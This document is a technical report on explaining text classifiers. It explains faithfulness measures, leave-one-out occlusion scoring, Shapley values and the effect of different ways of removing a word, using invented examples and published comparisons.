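# Leave-one-out attribution and self-explaining models for text classifiers

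## Classifiers, attributions and faithfulness

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one class from a fixed list. Spam filters do this with email, and sentiment classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers learn the task from labelled examples. Those that use neural networks learn so many parameters that even their developers cannot tell from them why a given review was classified as positive. Many researchers have tried to explain such predictions, usually by identifying the words that influenced them. One method, called leave-one-out or occlusion, deletes each word in turn from the input to a trained classifier and measures how much the output changes. Another trains the classifier from the start to mark the words behind its own predictions, which makes it a self-explaining model.

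Knowing which words influenced a classifier can reveal problems with its decisions. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that screens résumés. If an explanation shows that "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" affected the hiring recommendation, the employer has found a possible bias without first collecting data on anyone's gender. They also cite an investigation of automated hiring which found that a hospital accepted only candidates with programming experience, when it needed people to type patient data into a computer. Fairness metrics track attributes that somebody thought of in advance, and nobody would have thought of programming experience. But an explanation only helps in such cases if it is right about the classifier.

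### What goes in and what comes out

A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In the examples below, every word is one token. A forward pass is one run of the model on one input, and the number of forward passes is a convenient measure of how much computation an explanation takes.

The model outputs a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. With two classes, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The inverse is z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With more classes, the model produces one logit for each, and a similar function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

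Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a worked example of a classifier that reduces a film review to six features, including a count of positive words (3) and a count of negative words (2). The classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight, 2.5 for positive words and −5.0 for negative words, and adds everything up to get a logit of 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. In a model this small, the weights already serve as an explanation, because they show that each negative word lowers the logit by twice as much as each positive word raises it. A neural network learns its own features and stacks many such calculations, so its individual weights can't be interpreted this way.

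An invented classifier, simple enough to check by eye, makes the later ideas easier to pin down. It reads the review "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending" and computes

P(positive) = 0.5 + 0.4 (if "brilliant" or "superb" is present) − 0.2 (if "dull" is present)

An empty text scores 0.5. The full review scores 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the prediction is positive. Because of the "or", one word of praise adds the full 0.4 and a second adds nothing.

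Equal changes in probability can correspond to different changes in logits. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the logit from 0 to about 0.85, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds another 1.35. A word can therefore look more or less important depending on whether an explanation uses probabilities or logits.

### Attributions and rationales

An attribution gives each token a number for how much it counted for or against the prediction. One possible attribution for the invented review gives "brilliant" +0.2, "superb" +0.2, "dull" −0.2 and every other word 0, which splits the 0.4 evenly between the two words of praise. A rationale is a subset of the tokens with no numbers attached, such as {brilliant, superb}. It shows which words to look at, but not their relative weight or whether each one counted for or against the prediction.

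People often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the k tokens with the highest scores. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which built a benchmark from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, set k for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales. Since any single cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, it also averaged results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. Converting an attribution this way can lose information. For the invented review above, k = 2 gives {brilliant, superb} and drops "dull" because its score is negative, although the word clearly affects the classifier's output. With k = 1, the two words of praise tie, and an arbitrary rule has to pick one.

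In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) report that some researchers prefer the term "highlight" to "rationale" because they think "rationale" suggests a human-like intention that a model may not have. The older term is still common, and this report uses it without implying such an intention.

### Post-hoc explanations and self-explaining models

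Either form of explanation can come from a method applied after training or from the model itself. A post-hoc explanation is computed for an already trained classifier, without changing it. For example, a developer downloads a sentiment classifier, deletes "superb" from a review and notes how the classifier's output changes. A self-explaining model is trained to give an explanation together with its prediction. One part of the model might pick a few words out of the review, and another part might predict the class from those words alone.

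The choice reflects a disagreement about which models can be explained. According to Madsen and colleagues, people who favour designed-in explanations (the "intrinsic" paradigm) hold that only a model built to be explained can be explained. People who favour post-hoc methods think that ordinary models can be explained too, though this may be hard, and that a method that works on any model is more useful in practice. The practical argument has some force, because many companies lack the staff to build a custom interpretable model, so they choose a strong pre-trained one and think about explanations afterwards.

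Definitions of self-explaining models also vary. Madsen and colleagues use "self-explaining" only for models that output their own explanations, chiefly chatbots that write them in prose, and treat these as separate from the intrinsic paradigm. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 methods, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) use "self-explanatory" for any model that produces its explanation at the same time as its prediction. The broader sense is more useful for a comparison with leave-one-out.

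Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a self-explaining model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism in which a network computes weights that set how much each position in the text contributes to the next step. Researchers used to read these weights as attributions, but later work cast doubt on the practice. One reason, according to Madsen and colleagues, is that in the classic models a recurrent network has already mixed information between positions before attention is applied, so a high weight at the position of "superb" need not be a high weight on the word itself.

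### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attention weights may lack faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could follow it. In the other example, users are asked which words they would rely on themselves, and their answer is then presented to them as the explanation of the model. This explanation would have nothing to do with the model, but the users would find it entirely plausible.

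The same thing can happen with a single rationale. Take {brilliant, superb} as the explanation for the invented review. It looks right, and for the invented classifier it is at least partly right. Now suppose a different classifier ignores the words and gives 0.7 to any text with two commas, so the review gets the same score as before. The rationale {brilliant, superb} is just as plausible, because neither the words nor the reader have changed, but it is now completely unfaithful. A rationale consisting of the two commas would be faithful, but most people would find it implausible.

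Plausibility is a poor test of faithfulness because an explanation that seems wrong to people may still describe the model correctly. Lyu and colleagues consider an explanation according to which a sentiment classifier relies on "the" and "a" rather than on "awesome" and "great". The explanation may be faulty, or the classifier may really rely on "the" and "a" because of some accident in its training data. People cannot tell which is true from the oddness of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since people who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

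Whether an explanation helps its users is also a poor guide to its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better, so they do better with the system than without it, even though the highlighted tokens are random.

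Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can cause harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that US lenders must already state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant. Under the official interpretation of the rule, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, however convincing other reasons might seem.

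Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so nearly all explanations would fail a yes-or-no standard.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two most familiar measures of a rationale's faithfulness go back to conditions in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). The first condition is that the rationale alone should give the same prediction as the full text. The second is that the text that remains without the rationale should leave the label more uncertain, by a set margin. A third condition keeps the rationale short and, as far as possible, in one piece, because otherwise the whole text would trivially meet the first.

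DeYoung and colleagues turned the first two conditions into numbers. Write s for the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the full text, x for that text and R for the rationale. Then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Low sufficiency is good, because it means that little probability is lost when only the rationale remains. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the prediction suffers when the rationale goes. Both can be negative. A negative sufficiency means that the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text. The two together take three forward passes, however long the text is. (The direction is a convention. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, and confines it to between 0 and 1.)

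For the invented review s(x) is 0.7, and four possible rationales come out as follows.

| Rationale R | s(R alone) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | s(x without R) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {brilliant} | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| {brilliant, superb} | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| {brilliant, superb, dull} | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| {cast, script} | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

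The word "brilliant" alone is enough for a positive prediction. It scores 0.9, more than the full review, because the full review also contains "dull", which lowers the score. But the prediction does not depend on "brilliant", since "superb" keeps it positive when "brilliant" is removed. So {brilliant} does as well as {brilliant, superb} on sufficiency, and no better than the irrelevant {cast, script} on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale can mean either that its words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them, and that the rationale alone does not show which is meant.

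The rationale in the third row, {brilliant, superb, dull}, contains exactly the words that the formula uses, and it is the only one of the four that reproduces the original 0.7, as the 2019 condition required. It still does worse on both measures than the rationale without "dull", because both favor words that support the predicted class, and "dull" counts against it. The two measures also rank it and {brilliant} in opposite orders, a small example of the disagreement among tests of faithfulness.

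Real text has the same kind of redundancy. Wiegreffe and Marasović show a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer won't waste any more words on it. Highlighting only "extraordinarily horrendous" is not comprehensive, because the remark about wasting words also shows that the review is negative. In their example of an insufficient highlight, the classifier must say whether one sentence follows from another. The highlighted words "man running on the sidewalk" all come from the second sentence, but the classifier also needs the first sentence to compare them with.

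In DeYoung and colleagues' own results, plausibility and these measures sometimes rank methods differently. They compared attention weights with LIME, a post-hoc method that runs the classifier on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven, though on one the gap was under 0.01. On film reviews, removing the top-ranked tokens lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.187 with LIME's ranking, 0.129 with attention's and 0.058 with a random one. LIME's sufficiency was negative, at −0.079, on a reading-comprehension dataset. Even the human marks are not a safe standard, since *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* warns that a rationale resembling them may still score badly on both measures.

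DeYoung and colleagues offered the two formulas as a starting point and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still uses them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) complain that most definitions of faithfulness are informal or amount to one particular test. They propose two conditions instead. The scores should predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed inputs should be of a kind that the model was trained on. Neither formula above checks the second condition, and a review cut down to the single word "brilliant" may be unlike anything in a real classifier's training data.

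The invented classifier has a formula we can consult, but it is still not obvious whether to say that it used "brilliant", because "superb" would have led to the same classification. A trained network has no formula that a person could read, so it is even harder to know which words it used.

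## Leave-one-out: scoring a word by deleting it

A direct way to find out whether a trained network used a word is to delete the word and run the network again. Leave-one-out does this for every token in the text, one at a time. If f(x) is the classifier's output for the text x, the score of token i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

The procedure is short:

1. Run the classifier on the full text, choose a class (usually the predicted one) and record its output, f(x).
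2. Delete the first token, run the classifier on the remaining text and subtract the new output from f(x).
3. Put the token back, delete the next one, and go on to the end of the text.

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 forward passes for a text of n tokens. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

A shortened version of the invented review, "brilliant cast, dull ending", scores 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. Without "brilliant" the output falls to 0.3, so "brilliant" gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Without "dull" it rises to 0.9, so "dull" gets −0.2. The other two words get 0. Here leave-one-out recovers exactly the numbers in the classifier's formula.

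A positive score means the word supported the chosen class, and a negative score means the word counted against it. The sign depends on the class. If we explain the probability of "negative" instead, "dull" gets +0.2 and "brilliant" gets −0.4.

The idea is older than neural text classifiers. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published a version for classifiers in general in 2008. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) describes their method as comparing a prediction with the average prediction over other values of a single feature. Zeiler and Fergus later did something similar with images, moving a grey patch across a picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses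 the name Occlusion-1 for replacing one feature at a time with zero. The examples here delete the word, though the choice of replacement can change the scores.

### Choosing the output and the unit

The output f can be a probability, a logit or the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With two classes, the logit and the log-odds are the same.

For a single text and class, switching from probability to log-odds cannot change the order of the words. Every score starts from the same f(x), and log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so the deletion that leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-odds. The sizes of the scores can change a lot, though. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of an emergency-room note with two warning signs, either of which is enough for an urgent classification. Deleting one sign might lower the log-odds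 from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. If the probability started at 0.70, the same 1.7 fall in log-odds would lower it to 0.30. Probability scores therefore tend to be small when the classifier is very confident, which matters when comparing or averaging scores across texts.

With three or more classes, using the raw logit can also change how the words rank. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, which gives the first class a probability of 0.67. Deleting some word raises the second logit to 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The first class now has a probability of 0.47, so the word scores 0.20 in probability and 0 in logits. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses logits by default because converting them to probabilities makes each class's score depend on the other classes. But a person who wants to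 know why the classifier preferred one class to another probably wants to know about a word that lowered the other class's logit.

The same library also lets users choose whether to delete tokens, words or sentences. The default is words, because pieces of words are hard to interpret. A tokenizer may split the blood-pressure reading "68/40" into several pieces, and deleting one of them can leave a different number. The scores of the pieces need not add up to the score of the whole word. However, the choice made little difference to leave-one-out in Delaunay's tests, where the comprehensiveness of its rankings changed by at most 0.011 between words and pieces.

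Deleting a sentence removes many words at once, so it changes the text more than deleting a single word. With images, Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the removed patch strongly affected the result, and only larger patches highlighted the main subject of the picture.

### Early results on film reviews

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, were early to apply the method to neural text classifiers. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews with five labels from very negative to very positive. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward. The plain version labeled 45.3 percent of sentences correctly. An LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network retains, reached 50.1 percent, and a bidirectional LSTM, which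 reads the text in both directions, reached 52.6 percent.

Their score is a relative one. Let L be the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so that L is near 0 when the network is confident and right. The score of a word is then

(L(x without the word) − L(x)) / L(x)

(The paper's formula has the opposite sign, but its reported scores follow the convention used here.) Li and colleagues ranked words for a whole network by averaging each word's score over all the test examples that contained it.

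Strong sentiment words scored highest. The top three for the bidirectional LSTM were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). For the ordinary LSTM, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" both scored 32, while the plain network's highest score was 8.3, for "pathetic". Scores are relative to the correct label, so "dreadful" has a positive score because it helps the network recognise a negative review.

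Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional LSTM was the most sensitive to sentiment words and the plain network the least, presumably because of the gates. Most of their figures fit this. "Disaster" scored 3.7 in the bidirectional LSTM, 3.4 in the ordinary one and only 0.02 in the plain network. "Hated" is an exception, scoring higher in the plain network than in the ordinary LSTM. Dividing by L(x) also makes such comparisons hard to interpret. A word scores about 103 if deleting it takes the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, but only about 1.1 if the probability starts at 0.60 and falls to the same value. Words can therefore score much higher in a network that starts out more confident, which may explain some of the gap between the three networks.

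The negative scores were arguably more useful, because they identified words that had pushed the network toward the wrong label. The bidirectional LSTM's most negative score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review with a negative label. A score of −0.90 means that deleting the word removed 90 percent of L, as when the probability of the correct label goes from 0.10 to 0.79. "Skip" also scored negatively in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is praise. Li and colleagues noticed that the errors tended to involve concessions like the one about Michelle Williams, irony, the word "should", and emotional words that describe the plot without expressing an opinion of the film.

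This kind of error analysis requires the correct label, so it works on a labelled test set but not on a new review. If we score the predicted class instead, and "revelatory" led the network to wrongly predict "positive", the word gets a positive score because it supported that prediction.

### When one word can stand in for another

The full invented review, "brilliant cast, superb script, dull ending", is harder for leave-one-out than the short one. Deleting either "brilliant" or "superb" leaves the other, so the output stays at 0.7 and both words score 0. "Cast", "script" and "ending" also score 0 because the classifier ignores them. Only "dull" has a nonzero score, −0.2, so the explanation shows no word that supports the positive prediction.

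Štrumbelj and Kononenko made this objection to the 2008 method, which one of them had helped to invent. In their example, hiding the first value in "1 OR 1" leaves the answer at 1, so that value seems irrelevant. The second value seems irrelevant for the same reason, and nothing is left to account for the answer. The documentation of an R package that includes the 2008 method, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, warns that the method is fast but might miss explanations that are expressed redundantly in the model.

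Deleting both words of praise together would expose the problem, since the output then falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the prediction becomes negative, but it is hard to know which words to delete together. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, which in the invented review is {brilliant, superb}. Trying every combination is impossible for a long text, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose the deletions, while the classifier stayed fixed. They rewarded this model only if the class changed, and gave it a smaller reward the more words it deleted. They tested the method on hotel reviews averaging 120 words, with classifiers that rated one aspect of the hotel, such as its service or location. The deletions for a bidirectional LSTM were longer than those for a network with attention, and sometimes included remarks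 about a different aspect of the hotel. Such a search produces a rationale without scores, and it leaves out words like "dull" that count against the prediction.

### When words only work together

Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose that a classifier gives these probabilities of a positive review:

f("not bad") = 0.8, f("bad") = 0.1, f("not") = 0.5, f(empty text) = 0.5

Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the classifier's output from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, so "bad" scores 0.3. The scores add up to 1.0, although the whole phrase raises the output by only 0.3 over an empty text.

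This error has the same source as the zeros for "brilliant" and "superb". *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that a word's occlusion score is the sum of its own effect and the full value of every interaction it takes part in. A word's own effect is the change in output when it is added to the empty text, which is 0 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad". Together the two words change the output by +0.3, so their interaction is 0.3 − (0 − 0.4) = 0.7. Leave-one-out adds the full 0.7 to each word's own effect, so "not" scores 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 and "bad" scores −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3.

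In the review, "brilliant" and "superb" each have an effect of +0.4 alone, and their combined effect is also +0.4. Their interaction is therefore −0.4, which cancels each word's own effect in its leave-one-out score. An interaction among three words would be counted three times in the sum of the leave-one-out scores, once for each word.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the standard name "completeness" for the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the output for some reference input, such as an empty text. Leave-one-out meets this requirement if the effects of the words simply add up, as in the short review, where 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7 − 0.5. It fails for the full review, where the scores add up to −0.2 but the difference is +0.2.

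### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed a solution from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The method starts from an empty text and adds the words back one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each word.

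The words in "not bad" can be added in only two orders. "Not" changes the output by 0 when it comes first and raises it from 0.1 to 0.8 when it comes second, for an average of 0.35. "Bad" lowers the output by 0.4 when it comes first and raises it by 0.3 when it comes second, for an average of −0.05. In the invented review, "brilliant" adds 0.4 in the half of the orders where it comes before "superb" and nothing in the other half, so it averages 0.2, as does "superb". "Dull" subtracts 0.2 in every order, so its average is −0.2.

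| Text | Word | Output without the word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented review (0.7) | brilliant | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| | superb | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| | dull | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| | cast, script, ending (each) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| "not bad" (0.8) | not | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| | bad | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

The general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

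where S runs over all subsets of the other words and s is the number of words in S. When S contains all the other words, the difference in the second bracket is the leave-one-out score. So leave-one-out uses just one of the many comparisons that go into a Shapley value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also show that the formula splits every interaction equally among the words in it, which is why "not" and "bad" get half of 0.7 each on top of their own effects.

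This method is appealing partly because it is the only way of dividing the credit that has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total change, words with identical effects get equal scores, a word that never changes the output gets 0, and adding two classifiers' outputs also adds their scores.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the classifier on every subset of the words. Two words have 4 subsets and the six-word review has 64, but a text of 20 words has more than a million, so in practice people use a sample. Delaunay used KernelSHAP with at most 512 subsets. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to the outputs for the sampled subsets. On ten test inputs, the rankings correlated at 0.81 to 0.84 with those from 1,024 subsets, so the scores still depended to some extent on the sample.

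A less expensive compromise is to look for interactions between pairs. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, start with every word as its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two clusters that interact most. With leave-one-out as the scoring method, the interaction between clusters A and B comes from

f(x) − f(x without A) − f(x without B) + f(x without both)

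The interaction between "brilliant" and "superb" is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4, and between "brilliant" and "cast" it is 0. The method merges the pair with the largest interaction, regardless of sign, so it merges "brilliant" and "superb" first and then scores them as a unit. Earlier methods of this kind could merge only neighbouring words, so they would have had to include "cast" as well. The computation grows with the square of the number of words, which is much more than leave-one-out needs but far less than scoring every subset.

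### Comparisons on trained classifiers

Invented examples show that leave-one-out can fail, but not how often. Ju and colleagues compared several methods on BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018, which they had trained to classify film reviews and pairs of sentences. They deleted or blanked out each method's top 10 or 20 percent of words and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. Averaged over all conditions, it fell by 52.5 percentage points with leave-one-out, 53.5 with an approximation to Shapley values, 56.2 with LIME and 62.8 with their own method, which groups words into clusters. Leave-one-out was thus close to the other methods that score single words, and grouping words helped more than switching between those methods.

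Delaunay's 2026 audit tested newer classifiers, small "decision models" that take a text and a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each answer in one forward pass. The main comparison used 100 inputs and Tev1-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Some inputs came from e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Delaunay averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the same cutoffs as DeYoung and colleagues, from the top 1 to the top 50 percent of words, and measured comprehensiveness in both log-odds and probability.

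The audit also included a test with a known answer. Delaunay instructed four models, including Tev1-0.8B, to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". In some cases one code word was enough, and in others the note had to contain both. For cases where a model obeyed the instruction, the audit reports the share of the k top-ranked words that were code words, where k is the number of code words.

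| Method | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness in log-odds (higher is better) | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness in probability (higher is better) | e-SNLI: sufficiency (lower is better) | Either of two code words | Any of three code words | Both of two code words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4.138 | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.714 | 0.643 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 4.803 | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.893 | 0.571 | 0.981 |
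| KernelSHAP on probabilities | 4.709 | 0.658 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 4.927 | 0.664 | 0.287 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Random order | 1.496 | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.231 |

Leave-one-out scored lower than the other methods on comprehensiveness, though it did far better than a random order. The design of the test explains part of this gap. When the top few percent of a text is a single word, no method can beat leave-one-out, because its top word is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the output most. Its whole deficit must therefore come from cases where the test deletes several words together, which leave-one-out never does.

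On e-SNLI, the paper's own figures give leave-one-out better sufficiency than two of the three other methods, although its text says that LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP are consistently better. Leave-one-out also did best on e-SNLI when Delaunay started from an empty text and added words back in order of rank, with an average probability of 0.790 along the way against 0.740 to 0.774 for the others. On invented emergency-room notes, it came last among the four methods on all of these measures. Its top words agreed best with the words that people had marked in e-SNLI and with the warning signs that a program had planted in the emergency-room notes. But such agreement only means that an explanation points to words that ought to matter, so it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

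The code words are better evidence, since the experimenter knew what had triggered the classification. When either of two words was enough, deleting one left the probability of an emergency at 0.97 or higher because the other was still there, as with "superb" and "brilliant". Leave-one-out still found 71 percent of the code words, presumably because even a tiny change can put a word at the top of the ranking if the other words have no effect. KernelSHAP found all of them. When the rule required both words, leave-one-out found them every time. However, this test uses only the ranking of the words, so it can't detect the double counting in "not bad". There were also only 26 to 28 cases for each of these rules.

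### What a leave-one-out score is good for

An advantage of leave-one-out is that each score is the exact change in the output from a single deletion. Deleting "brilliant" from the invented review leaves the output at 0.7, which anyone can check by running the classifier again. A Shapley value can't be checked this way. The Shapley value of "brilliant" is 0.2, but deleting the word lowers the output by either 0.4 or nothing, depending on the other words present. Ancona and colleagues make a similar point about methods that compute scores by working backwards through a network, which are faster but produce scores that are hard to relate to any actual change in the output.

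Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which properties one prefers. This seems right for "bad" in "not bad", where +0.3 and −0.05 are correct answers to different questions. It is less reassuring for people who have a definite question and get the answer to another one. Suppose the résumé with the "Woman's Chess Club" also lists a women's college. Deleting either one alone might leave the hiring recommendation unchanged, so both would score about 0. An applicant could correctly conclude that leaving out the chess club would not have helped, but an employer who concludes that the program ignores gender may be badly mistaken.

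## What it means to remove a word

A leave-one-out score compares a classifier's output on a text with its output on a version that lacks one word. The missing word can be replaced with something else or deleted so that the gap closes. This choice is called the absence baseline, and it can greatly change the scores.

### Absence baselines on one sentence

The table shows six ways to remove "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece.", a sentence from *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020). The black square stands for a special symbol.

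| Absence baseline | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | It's a. |
| Unknown-word symbol | It's a ■. (the symbol for words outside the model's vocabulary) |
| Mask symbol | It's a ■. (the symbol for a hidden word in the pre-training of models such as BERT) |
| Zero vector | The same number of tokens, but with zeros in place of the numbers that represent "masterpiece" inside the network |
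| Attention mask | The full sentence, but the network's other positions cannot draw on "masterpiece" |
| Replacement by a language model | "It's a classic.", "It's a failure." and so on, with the outputs averaged |

Attention masks also allow partial removal. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives each token a weight between 0 (keep) and 1 (delete), so its algorithm can estimate all of a text's leave-one-out scores together instead of running the model separately for each token.

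The baseline can strongly affect the scores. Suppose a classifier treats all ungrammatical text as negative, a possibility that Harbecke and Alt raise. It gives "It's a masterpiece." a 0.98 probability of being positive, and any ungrammatical text 0.02. Deleting either "masterpiece" or "a" makes the sentence ungrammatical and lowers this probability by 0.96, so both words score 0.96. In the negative review "It's a failure.", every deletion leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.98, so every word scores 0, even "failure".

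A language model can also fill the gap. If it suggests "film" 50 percent of the time, "classic" 30 percent and "failure" 20 percent, and the classifier gives the resulting sentences 0.55, 0.95 and 0.02, the weighted average is 0.56, so "masterpiece" scores 0.42. If "a" is removed instead, the language model would nearly always suggest "a" again, so "a" scores about 0.

Researchers still disagree about the simpler baselines. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask symbol, on the grounds that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar to the model. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left the mask symbol out of their comparison because they considered it unfamiliar to the classifier. The symbol appears in BERT's pre-training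 data, but normally not in the data used to train a classifier built on BERT.

### The out-of-distribution objection

An input unlike those in a model's training data is called out-of-distribution. The objection to leave-one-out on these grounds goes as follows:

1. A text with a word removed is unlike the texts the classifier learned from.
2. A classifier's outputs on unfamiliar text are unreliable.
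3. So the change in output may not measure how much the classifier relied on the word.

The word removed and the training data both affect how unfamiliar the shortened text is. Removing "brilliant" from "brilliant cast" leaves ordinary English, but removing "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves the incomplete "It's a." Some training data contains plenty of incomplete or faulty text. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, includes phrases as well as whole sentences. CoLA, a dataset for judging grammar, includes ungrammatical sentences on purpose.

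*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful figures on reliability. It reports how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost on altered texts from SST (film reviews), e-SNLI and MultiRC (reading comprehension, with about 299 tokens per example).

| Change to the text | SST (87.8% on full texts) | e-SNLI (90.9%) | MultiRC (69.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
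| One token replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one word does little harm, and some of the loss is legitimate because a text without its key word may no longer support the right label. So the objection is much weaker for leave-one-out than for methods that delete many words at once.

However, a leave-one-out score can be misleading even when the predicted class, and therefore accuracy, stays the same. Kim and colleagues give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which their classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol, which normally fills the empty space after a short text, lowers this to 0.890. In base-2 log-odds, the scale they use, the comma scores 2.5, which is a high score for a punctuation mark.

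Unfamiliar input can also push predictions toward a particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call this missingness bias. They measure it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with parts removed at random. In their example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changes the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. They report that the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is removed, which again suggests that leave-one-out suffers less than methods that remove more.

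The objection's conclusion is usually stated with too little care. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that if a trained model's output changes after a word is replaced, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. A model that had seen texts with replaced words in training might respond differently, but it would be a different model.

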